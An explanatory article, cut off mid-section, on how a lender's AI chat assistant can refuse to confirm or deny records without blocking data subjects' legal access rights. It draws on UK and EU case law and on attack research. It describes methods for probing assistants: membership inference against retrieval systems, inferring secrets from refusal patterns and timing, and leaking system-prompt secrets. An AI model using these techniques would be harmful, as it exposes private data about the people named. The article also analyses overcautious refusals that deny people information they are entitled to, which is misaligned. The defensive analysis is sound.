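# When an AI assistant's refusal to confirm or deny conflicts with a user's legal right to know

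## The conflict and the terms needed to describe it

A refusal to confirm or deny is a reply that does not reveal whether the requested information exists. Government agencies have given such replies since the 1970s, at first to protect state secrets and later also to protect personal privacy. Companies and public bodies now run AI assistants with access to customer records, and those assistants need a policy for users who enter a name and ask what is on file. Refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists protects the named person from strangers, but it can also stop that person from seeing their own data, learning why a decision went against them, or challenging it.

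A lender's website might have a chat assistant that receives the same question three times in one day: does Maria Lopez have a declined loan application on file? Maria asks because she wants to know what information the lender holds about her and why it turned her down. Her former partner asks because a "yes" would help him in a dispute over money. The third question comes from a script that someone is using to check thousands of names and build a list of people in financial trouble. Each time, the assistant receives only the same line of text with Maria's name in it.

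If the assistant answers, the former partner and the script get protected information they are not entitled to, which is a false disclosure. If it only refuses, Maria has no working way to get information she is entitled to, which is a wrongful refusal. The script's series of questions is a probing attack, an attempt to extract protected information from the assistant's answers, refusals or other behaviour.

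### Who owes the duty

The developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation that puts the assistant in front of users, here the lender. The user is whoever is typing. The data subject is the person the data is about, who under UK law must be an identified or identifiable living individual. Maria is the data subject in all three conversations but the user in only one. Most of the trouble arises because the law gives rights to the data subject, who may not be the user talking to the assistant.

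The legal duty usually falls on the deployer. Here that is the lender, which has to answer Maria because it took her application, decided on it and kept the record. The developer shapes the model's default behavior and may have legal duties over data it holds, but it normally doesn't control Maria's loan file. The assistant has no legal duties, but the lender can meet or breach its duties through the assistant's responses.

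Three of Maria's rights matter here. The right of access, which California law calls the "right to know", lets her learn whether the lender holds data about her and obtain it. The right to explanation entitles her to hear how or why an automated system reached a decision about her. The right to contest lets her challenge a decision or a record and have it reviewed. A flat refusal can block all three, because she cannot ask about or dispute a record if she cannot find out that it exists.

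The lender does not have to satisfy any of them in an open chat window, though. Maria might log in to her account, or send a request form that the lender checks against her identity documents. Either would be a verified channel, meaning a route where the lender has established who is asking. An assistant that declines to answer but names a verified channel that works has given a redirect.

### What counts as a refusal to confirm or deny

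Several replies sound like a refusal to confirm or deny but either reveal more or mislead the user. The wording below is invented for the lender's case.

| Reply | Possible wording | What the former partner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to confirm or deny | "I can't say here whether we hold anything about a named person." | Nothing, if everyone gets the same reply |
| Withholding admitted information | "Ms Lopez's application is confidential." | She applied |
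| No record found | "We have no application under that name." | She did not apply, at least under that name |
| Lying | "We have no application under that name", when there is one | Something false |

A well-meaning clerk or model slips most easily into the confidentiality reply, which sounds protective but reveals that a record exists. The lie is worded like an honest "no record found", so once a lender is known to lie this way, its honest denials can't be trusted either. Maria gets the same false reply as everyone else and may believe it.

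In *Dr Lucy Catherine Hawking v The Nursing and Midwifery Council & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears UK freedom of information appeals, considered among other points whether a refusal amounted to an admission or a lie. Hawking had asked the nursing regulator whether its predecessors had struck a named nurse off the register for misconduct. The regulator replied that it "may" hold the information and could not release it. Her barrister argued that "may" admitted a probability, and that the two halves of the reply together amounted to lying. The tribunal rejected both arguments, finding that "may" acknowledged only a possibility and that the reply was clumsy but not untrue.

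A uniform refusal takes the same form whether or not the information exists. It avoids revealing anything only if the assistant gives it for every name and to every asker, however well a single reply is worded.

### Origin in the Glomar case

In March 1975 several news organisations reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, publicly listed as a research ship belonging to the Summa Corporation, belonged to the US government and had taken part in a secret operation. More stories followed about the CIA's efforts to talk the press out of publishing. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, requested the agency's records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. According to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), part of the US National Archives, no agency had given this answer before, and Americans still call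 it a "Glomar response". A "yes" from the CIA would have been an official acknowledgement, which the leaked story already in the newspapers was not.

In *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit considered the CIA's refusal to say whether it had the records Phillippi requested. The court treated the refusal as if she had asked for a document reading either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not", and the CIA had withheld that document. On this view, the existence of a record is itself information, which may or may not deserve protection.

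Phillippi accepted that the government could sometimes refuse to confirm or deny, but she objected that the CIA had justified its refusal in sealed affidavits she could not answer. The court agreed with her. The agency first had to explain in public, in as much detail as possible, why it could neither confirm nor deny, and she had to have a chance to test the explanation before a judge turned to secret material. One judge dissented, arguing that the CIA's own statute already exempted it from the whole procedure. According to a later D.C. Circuit opinion, after the case went back to the lower court, the new Carter administration dropped the refusal, and the government acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977. The refusal, which gave the practice its name, had lasted about two years.

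### Two separate duties, and the need for consistency

Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority must tell a requester whether it holds the information and, as a separate duty, must supply it if it does. The fullest account of how these duties differ is in guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act. An authority must first decide whether to say if it holds the information, and must consider that question separately from whether to supply it. The ICO expects that authorities will be able to answer in most cases. An authority may refuse to confirm or deny where a "yes" or "no" would itself disclose something exempt, or would harm the interest that the exemption protects.

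The Act binds only public authorities, so Maria's rights against a private lender come from data protection law. Cases under the Act are still the best source of detailed reasoning on when refusing to confirm or deny that information exists is justified, because tribunals have had to test such refusals against real requests.

Tribunals settled early that an authority must be able to refuse to confirm or deny even when it holds no information. In the APPGER case of 2012, which the ICO quotes, the First-tier Tribunal observed that if authorities could refuse only when they held something, every refusal would acknowledge that they held it. In a 2010 case involving the Metropolitan Police, the same tribunal had explained that whether an authority holds information is often a clue to its content or source, and that an honest denial today lets a later requester draw "the obvious conclusion" when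 no denial comes. Similarly, if the lender's assistant told the script "no application" for nearly every name and "I can't discuss that" for a few dozen, whoever ran the script could infer that those few dozen people had applied.

The ICO advises that an authority may refuse to confirm or deny without checking whether it holds the information, by considering what a "yes" or "no" to that type of question would reveal. An assistant can likewise refuse before it runs any search, so that it has no result to disclose by accident. The ICO also recommends that an authority publish a policy on which types of request it will answer this way. Under its long-standing extradition policy, the Crown Prosecution Service refused to confirm or deny until an arrest, so that its answers could not warn people to flee the country. Tribunals upheld the policy in a case about Julian Assange.

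None of this permits a blanket refusal. The authority has to identify the kind of information for which a "yes" or "no" does damage, and consistently refuse to confirm or deny whether it holds that kind. A narrower question is more likely to qualify. The ICO contrasts a request for all complaints about banks over six months, where admitting that some exist reveals nothing damaging, with a request for last month's complaints about one branch of one bank. Similarly, the lender's assistant can say that the lender declines some applications, but saying whether it declined Maria's may do damage.

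### When a bare yes or no does harm

The ICO guidance reports two of the Commissioner's decisions, one upholding a refusal to confirm or deny and one rejecting it. In the first, somebody asked the Greater London Authority whether the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, had an official car and what it cost. The authority refused to confirm or deny, and the Commissioner upheld the refusal. People would take either answer as showing whether the Mayor travelled by car, which would be useful to an attacker, and the threats against him were real. There was some public interest in knowing, but his safety outweighed it.

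A requester asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, for copies of its correspondence with a particular company. The regulator refused to say whether there was any, citing a statute that forbids it to disclose confidential information. The Commissioner agreed that the statute was the relevant one but ruled against the regulator, because confirming or denying that the correspondence existed would not itself disclose anything confidential. The requester would learn nothing about the instructions in the letters or about anything that third parties had told the regulator in confidence.

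People can easily make the mistake of thinking that if a record's contents are sensitive, its existence must be kept secret. The Cabinet Office also made this mistake in a case that the Upper Tribunal, the next court up, decided in 2016. It argued that revealing what ministers had said in Cabinet would be harmful, when the only question was whether Cabinet had discussed the topic. The same distinction between existence and contents applies to much of what a lender holds. Confirming that a customer has a file of correspondence, for example, reveals little about what is in it. But confirming that there is a record of a declined loan application reveals that the lender turned her down.

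### What the silence protects

An assistant that refuses to confirm or deny may be protecting other people's data, the requester's own data, or the deployer's instructions and decision logic. The justification for refusing is different for each, so a deployer that writes one rule for all three will handle at least one incorrectly.

When the former partner or the script asks about Maria, another person's data is at stake. A denial can reveal as much as a confirmation. Somebody once asked the Department for Education about complaints against Dominic Cummings, a former adviser there. According to the ICO, the Commissioner reasoned that a "yes" or a "no" would show whether there had been complaints, and that either fact was personal data about him.

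The protection is strong but not automatic, as the Bolton NHS case of 2025 showed. In October 2023 Lawrence Dunhill, a journalist at the *Health Service Journal*, asked Bolton NHS Foundation Trust for its governance reviews, including one by the accountancy firm PwC that his journal had already written about. The Trust admitted holding other reviews but refused to confirm or deny holding PwC's. The Commissioner backed the Trust, treating the personal-data ground for such refusals as absolute, so that the public interest did not have to be weighed. Jon Baines reported the outcome in *NCND for personal data*, on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs ("NCND" is the British shorthand for "neither confirm nor deny"). The tribunal called the Commissioner's approach "simply wrong" and held that the exemption was qualified. It then found that, given the journalist's legitimate interest in knowing,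 the Trust could say whether it held the review without unwarranted prejudice to the individual named in the case. The Trust had 28 days to respond properly (Ashby, *Dunhill v Information Commissioner and Bolton NHS Foundation Trust*, 2025).

In Hawking's case the First-tier Tribunal also treated the exemption as qualified, weighed the competing interests, and decided in favour of neither confirming nor denying. It accepted that Hawking had a legitimate interest and no other way to get the information. But it gave more weight to the fact that a nurse would not expect such a disclosure decades later, and that the regulator's present policy is to publish a striking-off for only five years. Hawking did win on one small point. The regulator should have told her that she could complain to the Commissioner, because a requester must be told where to complain even when the refusal is justified.

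The First-tier Tribunal's *George Greenwood v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) has the facts closest to the lender's. Greenwood asked the business department whether outstanding government-backed pandemic loans had led it to oppose striking two companies off the register. Both companies had links to a serving MP. The department refused to confirm or deny because it feared an answer would harm the companies' commercial interests, but nobody had asked the companies whether it would. Neither had filed accounts for years, and the attempts to strike them off were already public. The tribunal found no real harm and ordered the department to answer. Maria's position is better than the companies' because she is a data subject and companies are not. Her former partner has nothing like Dunhill's or Greenwood's public-interest case, and the script has none at all.

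**The requester's own data.** British tribunals have upheld refusals to tell people whether a record about them exists, because a freedom of information answer is in law an answer to the whole world, not just to the requester. In *Steven Armstrong v The Information Commissioner* (2026), Armstrong had asked NHS Resolution, which handles legal claims against the health service, for expert opinions obtained in connection with his claim over his mother's death. He insisted on a freedom of information answer and pointed out that he knew the opinions existed and that the agency had acknowledged this. The First-tier Tribunal ruled against him because confirming that the agency held the opinions would have told the world that he had made a claim. What he already knew made no difference. The proper route was a subject access request, the procedure by which people obtain their own data.

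An open chat window has much the same problem, because the lender cannot tell who is reading. Once Maria has proved who she is, that reason for silence no longer applies. Armstrong's case also shows that sending people to the correct route can leave them with little. NHS Resolution had already handled his request as a subject access request, which was the correct route, and largely refused it, citing legal privilege. The First-tier Tribunal had no power to examine that refusal.

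When an assistant conceals **the deployer's instructions or decision logic**, there may be no data subject to protect. A lender might want to hide the instructions it gives its assistant, or the rules it uses to score applicants, because it fears people will game them. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, made a similar argument in the First-tier Tribunal case *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). Elsbury, whose business specialises in tax relief for research, had asked how HMRC used large language models to check claims for that relief. HMRC at first confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it, and repeated this on review. It switched to refusing to confirm or deny only when the Commissioner investigated. The Commissioner accepted the switch, reasoning that ambiguity makes fraudsters less sure of their chances.

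The tribunal rejected HMRC's refusal to confirm or deny. HMRC had already said twice that it held the information, so it was trying to force "the genie back in its bottle", and it had offered no evidence that a plain answer would help fraudsters. Claimants had also received letters that looked machine-written, and HMRC's refusal to answer strengthened their belief that officers were using AI, perhaps without authority, which discouraged honest claimants from applying.

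In the nurse's case, by contrast, the First-tier Tribunal remarked that even an accidental admission by the regulator would not have removed the nurse's protection. The most likely explanation is that the privacy belonged to the nurse, so the regulator could not give it up by mistake, whereas HMRC was protecting its own interest. A lender that withholds its scoring rules is doing the same as HMRC, and Maria would need those rules to understand why it declined her. If the lender has good reason to keep the details secret, it can usually admit that it uses a scoring system without revealing how the system works, so she at least knows there is something to ask about.

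## What probing attacks learn from answers and refusals

A probing attack can succeed without the assistant disclosing a record. An attacker running the script against the lender only needs the replies about people with a declined application to differ, on average, from the replies about everyone else. The difference might be in what the assistant answers, when it refuses, or how long it takes. An attacker could also pretend to be Maria, which is a problem for identity checks, but none of the attacks below needs a false identity.

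### What attackers try to find out

The simplest probe tests whether an account exists. A sign-in page that replies "wrong password" for one email address and "no such user" for another lets a stranger learn which address belongs to a customer. An assistant reveals the same thing if it offers to send a security code only when there is a phone number on file. This hardly matters for a supermarket, but simply having an account with a debt advice service or an addiction clinic is sensitive information.

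Membership inference tests whether a particular document, or a particular person's data, is in a system. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) explained that the attack establishes whether a given person's data was in a model's training data, but does not recover that training data. One of their examples was a model built from hospital discharge records, where anyone whose data is included must have been in hospital. They knew of no documented attack outside research.

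Assistants that handle customer records usually look them up on request instead of learning them in training. In this design, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a private database for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, answers tend to be more accurate and consistent when the database contains what the user asks about, a difference that an attacker can measure.

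In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) inferred whether a document was in a system's retrieval database from its answers to about 30 ordinary-looking questions, each easy to answer with the document and hard without it. The attack cost less than two cents per document, and a commercial filter for malicious input flagged only 5% of the questions.

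A year later Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, reduced the number of questions to five. They asked broad questions, so that each reply contained several facts, and used a second model to check every sentence against the attacker's own copy of the document. A question scores a point if the document supports at least one sentence of the reply, and loses a point if the reply amounts to "I don't know". The document's score is the average over the five questions. They tested this on three collections of scientific and medical papers, each with 1,000 documents in the database and 1,000 left out. In the best case, a document from inside the database outscored one from outside 99.1% of the time. With the threshold set so that only 1% of absent documents caused a false alarm, the attack still recognised 90.6% of those in the database. The attack worked less well on the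 smallest of the four models tested, where documents from inside outscored those from outside as little as 75.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Defences did not help much. GPT-4, used as a detector, caught about 6% of the attack's questions. A detector that caught more also flagged up to 88% of harmless questions.

These results have limits that matter for a lender. The attacker must already have the document. Somebody with a leaked letter could test whether the lender has it on file, but the former partner has only Maria's name and some guesses. The test collections were published papers, not customer files. Naseh and colleagues also found that models can often answer questions about a document from general knowledge, which makes it harder to tell whether the document is in the collection. This would probably be less of a problem with a private loan file, since the model should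 never have seen it elsewhere.

An attacker with no document can still narrow down the possibilities by elimination. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining candidates, so 20 well-chosen questions can single out one person among about a million. An attacker can also compare totals. Suppose the lender's assistant will tell anyone how many applications the lender declined last month from Maria's town (12), and how many of those came from people who are not vets (11). Maria is the town's only vet, so the two totals together reveal that the lender turned her down, even though neither mentions her.

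### How much one refusal gives away

Suppose the script has 10,000 names, and 5% of them, or 500 people, have a declined application with the lender. Before the script asks anything, each name has a 5% chance of being one of the 500. The effect of a refusal on that chance depends on how often the assistant refuses for people with a record and how often it refuses for people without one. If *p* is the starting probability and *a* and *b* are those two rates, Bayes' rule gives:

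P(record | refusal) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

| When the assistant refuses | Rate with a record (*a*) | Rate without (*b*) | Chance of a record after one refusal | After two independent refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when a record exists | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Mostly when a record exists | 90% | 10% | about 32% | 81% |

The last row is probably closest to how a model behaves when its only safeguard is an instruction to be careful. The model refuses to answer about 450 of the 500 people with a record and 950 of the 9,500 without one, so about 32% of the 1,400 refusals concern someone with a record. If the script repeats the question for those 1,400 people, 405 of those with a record and 95 of the others get a second refusal. Someone refused twice therefore has an 81% chance of having a record. A third refusal would raise that to about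 97%.

Repeated refusals help an attacker only if they are independent. If the model refuses to answer a question about a name because the name resembles a celebrity's, it will refuse again for the same reason, and the second refusal gives the attacker no new information. An attacker can partly avoid this problem by varying the question.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. An assistant that refused half the time for everyone would also leave the chance at 5% if its other replies revealed nothing. The same arithmetic applies to membership inference. If 5% of the candidate documents are in a database, one positive result from the five-question attack at its best raises the chance that the tested document is in the database to about 83%.

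### What database researchers worked out first

Database researchers were working on this problem by 1983, when Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet published *Answering Queries without Revealing Secrets*. The paper helped found what became controlled query evaluation, in which a program called a censor stands between the user and the database. The censor has a list of secrets and a log of everything the user probably knows, including earlier answers. Before each reply, it works out what the user could deduce from the log and the new answer together. If the user could deduce a secret, the censor refuses or lies.

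*Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) illustrates this with the health record of a patient called Lisa. The user knows that a broken arm means a low workload and a broken leg means high costs, but must not learn that Lisa has both a low workload and high costs. The user first asks whether she has a broken arm, and the censor answers truthfully because that answer is harmless alone. When the user then asks about her leg, the censor refuses. It would have answered the leg question if the user had asked it first, so a censor that judged each question separately would have missed the danger.

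Refusing only when the true answer would reveal a secret is a bad rule, because a user who knows it can conclude from any refusal that the true answer was the revealing one. Biskup's censor instead refuses if either a "yes" or a "no", added to the log, would imply a secret, regardless of which is true. If the user can already work out the correct answer, the censor gives it, since nothing remains to protect.

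This rule blocks many harmless answers. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert describe an employer's database that must not reveal that a job applicant has cancer. Telling the employer that an applicant is healthy would be harmless, but the censor has to refuse for healthy applicants too, because otherwise a refusal would reveal that the applicant has cancer. Biskup and Weibert consider the replies safe only if, for every secret, there is another possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have produced exactly the same replies to the whole series of questions.

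They also show that answering "I don't know" can reveal a secret. The user may be able to work out that the database would lack a piece of information only if the secret were true, so the censor sometimes has to refuse to admit that it has no answer. The five-question attack uses a cruder form of this inference by counting "I don't know" as evidence that a document is absent.

Lying has an advantage over refusing, because the user does not notice that anything is missing, but lies have to stay consistent with each other. Suppose the assistant lies about every declined application, and has truthfully said that the lender declined at least one of ten named people. If the script asks about all ten, it is told that none of them was declined, so at least one answer must be false. To prevent this, a lying system must hide the fact that at least one secret is true, as well as each secret itself,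 so the lender could hardly even admit that it turns some people down. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, compared the methods for users who don't know which facts are protected, and concluded that refusal can give more useful answers while keeping the same secrets. Biskup and Bonatti, in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, later covered refusing, lying and mixtures of the two in one framework that also accounts for whether users know what the policy protects.

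Related research concerns databases that give out statistics but must not reveal any one person's figure. An auditing program refuses to answer a question if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal such a figure. In the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov uses two examples from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim to show how the refusals themselves reveal figures.

The figures could be three people's debts, in thousands of pounds. A user asks for the sum and is told 15. The user then asks for the largest debt, and the auditor refuses to answer. The largest debt must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the user would not know whose it was, so the auditor could safely have answered. The auditor would therefore refuse only if the largest debt were exactly 5, which means that all three people owe 5.

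In the other example, every figure lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop the user from learning any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two figures, from which the user can infer that both are near 0 or both are near 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second figure therefore can't be near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50.

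Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) set out the remedy, which they called simulatable auditing, in *Denials leak information*, the journal version of work they first presented in 2005. The auditor must decide whether to answer using only what the user already has, namely the new question and the earlier questions and answers, and it looks at the data only after deciding to answer. Because the decision to refuse doesn't depend on the secret, the user could run the same procedure and predict every denial, so a denial adds nothing to what the user knows. The drawback in the debt example is that the auditor always denies the question about the largest debt once it has given out the sum, because three equal debts are possible, however unlikely.

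The ICO's advice that an authority may refuse without checking whether it holds the information applies the same rule to paper files.

### How language models break the rule

A developer can break the rule in training. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to stop answering questions about people who use the right to be forgotten. The researchers collected questions about 2,492 people from Wikipedia, picked the 466 about whom Meta's Llama 3 answered most accurately, and trained it to protect a tenth of them. Training it to reply "I don't know" hid the facts well, but the model also began giving that reply about people who weren't protected. The researchers therefore trained it on refusals that named the protected person, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]." This taught the model more precisely whom to protect, and its average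 score for protecting some people while still answering about others was 5.65 points above the best earlier method.

Because the special refusal is tied to specific names, an attacker could ask about every name in a directory and note which ones trigger it. This would produce a list of people who had asked to be forgotten, as in the first row of the table above. A generic "I don't know" is somewhat harder to exploit because models lack information about most people, though it would stand out for anyone famous.

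Instructions can fail in a similar way if the secret is in the text the model is working from. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) told three models not to confirm or deny guesses about a secret, then tested them with 20 attempts per condition. Two of the models refused 40% and 50% of the time when part of the secret was present, and never when it was absent. The third model never refused.

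A refusal can also contain the secret. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), 52 of 895 attempts to extract a protected value succeeded, and in 27 of those the model quoted the value while declining to give it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services show that reasoning to users. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that, across four families of such models, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected records about other people only in the reasoning, so a deployer that checked just the final answers would have missed them.

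Response time can also reveal information that a refusal is meant to withhold. If the assistant reads a user's loan files before refusing, but refuses immediately when its search finds none, the user can tell the cases apart by timing the replies. Chat services also store recently processed text to save computation, so a prompt that matches stored text gets a faster response, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). An attacker can use this to test guesses about what another user typed. Total response time can also be used to estimate how much text a model produced, according to *Whisper Leak* (2025). This mostly helps someone watching the network traffic, because the person asking can already see the reply.

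*Mirage* (2026) applies the uniformity rule to stored text. Its defence adjusts delays to follow the same probability distribution whether or not a guess matches, so that, apart from a small failure rate, an attacker cannot learn from the delay whether the guess matched.

Leaks through tool use are easier to overlook. An assistant might display "searching customer records" only for names that resemble a customer's, or hand the conversation to a human only when there is a file to discuss. Either difference can reveal whether a record exists, even if the refusal is carefully worded.

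The most reliable design follows directly from simulatable auditing. A component with no access to the records checks whether the question is of the protected kind and, if so, sends a fixed reply before any search begins. Checking replies afterwards is weaker. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes PromptKeeper, a tool that tests replies for signs of a leaked system prompt (the deployer's hidden instructions) and regenerates suspicious ones using a dummy prompt. This regeneration is sound because the model no longer has the secret in its prompt. But the tool regenerates only the replies it flags, so a slow reply may be a clue unless the tool also evens out the delays.

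### When silence protects nothing

A perfectly uniform refusal does not change the attacker's estimate. If the former partner has seen the lender's rejection letter on the kitchen table, he is already certain, so a refusal hides nothing from him, though it still protects Maria from the script. The people in Liu and colleagues' test set all had Wikipedia pages, so a refusal would hide only what a web search could find, and would reveal that the person had asked for protection. A refusal does withhold something from an attacker who has only heard a rumour, because someone who thinks it 60% likely that Maria was turned down would learn a good deal from a "yes".

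Refusing to answer also fails when another channel reveals the answer. The lender's chat assistant may refuse correctly while the lender's password-reset page shows anyone which email addresses it recognises. The assistant's own harmless output can also reveal the answer. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and then asked for stories and jokes. A model with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument of glowing wood. A guesser given two candidate words could pick the right one up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All seven models leaked, and telling them to suppress the word reduced the leakage but did not end it. Short jokes revealed almost nothing, which suggests that short fixed replies are safer than friendly improvised ones.

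*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a more serious attack, in which an adversary trained for the purpose recovered complete US Social Security numbers from the ordinary outputs of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when a model correctly refused to reveal a secret, its other replies carried some information about it. If that holds generally, it is safest to keep Maria's file out of the model's context until the lender knows who is asking.

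Refusing to answer only about some people can be worse than never refusing. If a lender's assistant gives a special refusal only about customers at particular risk, such as people hiding from a violent partner, a partner who asks can tell from the refusal that the person is one of those customers.

### What uniformity costs

The assistant must also withhold 9,500 harmless answers to protect the 500 people with a declined application. Most people who ask about themselves would have been relieved to hear that nothing was on file. Biskup and Weibert call withholding harmless answers a loss of cooperativeness and prove that, under their assumptions, no censor that relies on refusal can avoid it.

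Badly aimed refusals can also affect answers that need no protection. In one version of Liu and colleagues' method, the model's accuracy about protected people fell by 94%, but its accuracy about everyone else fell by almost a third. A cautious lender could easily end up with an assistant that won't explain how long the lender keeps declined applications, even though that information isn't secret.

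The greater harm is to people entitled to an answer, because in an open chat Maria gets the same refusal as the script. Under the theory, though, the decision to refuse may depend on things other than the secret, such as whether the person asking has logged in. A redirect to a verified channel therefore reveals nothing to the script, as long as everyone gets the same redirect. But it helps Maria only if she can use that channel. If the lender offers only a customer login, she may be shut out, because a rejected applicant may never have had an account.

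## The right to know what data is held

In the EU and the UK, people have a right by default to know what a refusal to confirm or deny withholds. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles Maria to confirmation of whether an organisation is processing personal data about her and, if it is, to the data itself. Storing data counts as processing, so the right covers a declined application in an archive. The UK kept a near-identical version of the regulation when it left the EU.

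Along with the data, the lender must tell her why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it expects to keep it, and where it came from if she didn't supply it. If the lender holds nothing, it has to tell her that.

Under Article 12, the lender must respond within one month of receiving her request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or she has made several, as long as it tells her why within the first month. The answer is normally free. If the lender refuses, it must give its reasons within the first month and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations need only make a reasonable and proportionate search, and in some cases they can pause the deadline while waiting for the person to clarify a request.

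The lender can therefore use the month to deal with Maria's request outside the chat, and it can first ask for proof of identity if it reasonably doubts who she is. An assistant that replies "I can't say here whether we hold anything about a named person" breaks no rule, as long as someone at the lender then deals with her request.

### Grounds for refusing

Under Article 15(4), giving Maria a copy of her data must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which can include trade secrets. If her file contains a note about her former partner's debts, the lender can black out that note. This limit applies to the copy, so it is seldom a reason to refuse to say whether a file exists. Under the regulation's preamble, the limit also should not be used to withhold everything.

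An organisation can refuse a request, or charge a fee for it, if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU considered how this applies to a person's first request (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, 2026). A man living in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and asked for his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing published reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man wanted at least €1,000 in compensation.

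The Court ruled that even a first request can be excessive. The company must show that the man made his request to manufacture a compensation claim, rather than to find out how it was using his data and whether that was lawful. A public record of many similar requests followed by claims can count as evidence. The Court left the German court to decide whether the man had acted abusively.

The Court also held that people can, in principle, claim compensation for uncertainty about whether anyone has processed their data. A refusal to confirm or deny produces that uncertainty, so organisations have a reason to be careful about staying silent. A claimant still has to prove actual damage, and gets nothing if their own conduct was its main cause.

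The ruling binds only EU countries. The law firm HSF Kramer considers it consistent with the ICO's guidance for the UK. Under that guidance, a request may be manifestly unfounded if the person clearly does not intend to exercise the right, or is acting maliciously.

The lender doesn't need any of these grounds to refuse the script or the former partner, because neither is the data subject or has a right of access. A solicitor acting with Maria's authority could exercise her right on her behalf.

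### Proposed changes in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would make access requests easier to refuse. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an organisation could reject a request or charge for it if the person was abusing their rights "for purposes other than protecting their data". The Commission also wanted to lower the burden of proof, so that the organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe a request was excessive.

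The wording about purposes could affect Maria, because she may want her file mainly to dispute the lender's decision, which someone could call a purpose other than protecting her data. Under current law, that motive doesn't disqualify her request. In 2023 the Court of Justice held in case C-307/22 that a dental patient who wanted records for a possible claim against the dentist was still entitled to a free first copy.

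The EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse, but argued in a joint opinion that it should depend on abusive intention. A June draft of the member states' position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved in that direction by requiring the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Another, which may worry someone preparing a lawsuit, is a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure".

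None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament was due to settle its own in February, after which the two can start negotiating. In November, Turki (2026) covered in *Digitaler Omnibus* a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

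### When a chat message starts the clock

The GDPR doesn't prescribe how to make a request. Under the ICO's guidance on the right of access, people can make requests aloud, in writing or over social media, to any part of an organisation, as long as they are clearly asking for their own data. They don't have to mention the law. The organisation can offer a form but can't require people to use it. On this reading, "What do you have on me?" typed into the lender's chat is a valid request, and the month for responding can start even if no member of staff ever sees the message.

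The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives organisations slightly more leeway in its 2023 guidelines on the right of access. An organisation that has provided a suitable channel can ignore a request sent to a random address, or through a channel clearly not meant for such requests. The Board's examples include writing to a driver or a cleaner, but it treats a customer's personal account manager as a proper contact. A chat assistant that customers use for questions about their accounts looks much more like the account manager than the cleaner.

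Maria asked whether Maria Lopez has a declined loan application on file. Anyone could have typed that, so it doesn't show that she is asking about herself. The ICO's *Information Access Templates*, a set of model replies for its own staff, says that if it is genuinely unclear whether somebody is making an access request, the time limit doesn't begin until the organisation has clarified that. The assistant can ask, "Are you asking for your own data?" If it asks everyone who enters a name, the question reveals nothing about what is on file.

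Suppose Maria answers yes and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that." The reply is right as protection against strangers. But the lender has received a valid request. If the assistant didn't pass it on, nobody is working on it, and a month later the lender is in breach. Staff reading the conversation would see nothing wrong with it, because the mistake was failing to log the request.

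Directing Maria to a working form is much better than a flat refusal, but it may still fall short under the ICO's guidance, because she has already made her request and shouldn't have to repeat it. In the safest design, the assistant records the request, tells her it has done so, and explains how the lender will check her identity. It can do this without searching for her file.

### Public questions and private ones

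Armstrong's case depended on the difference between a freedom of information answer, which goes to the whole world, and a subject access request. The ICO's *Can you confirm or deny holding the requested information?* has two more examples, both about anti-social behaviour.

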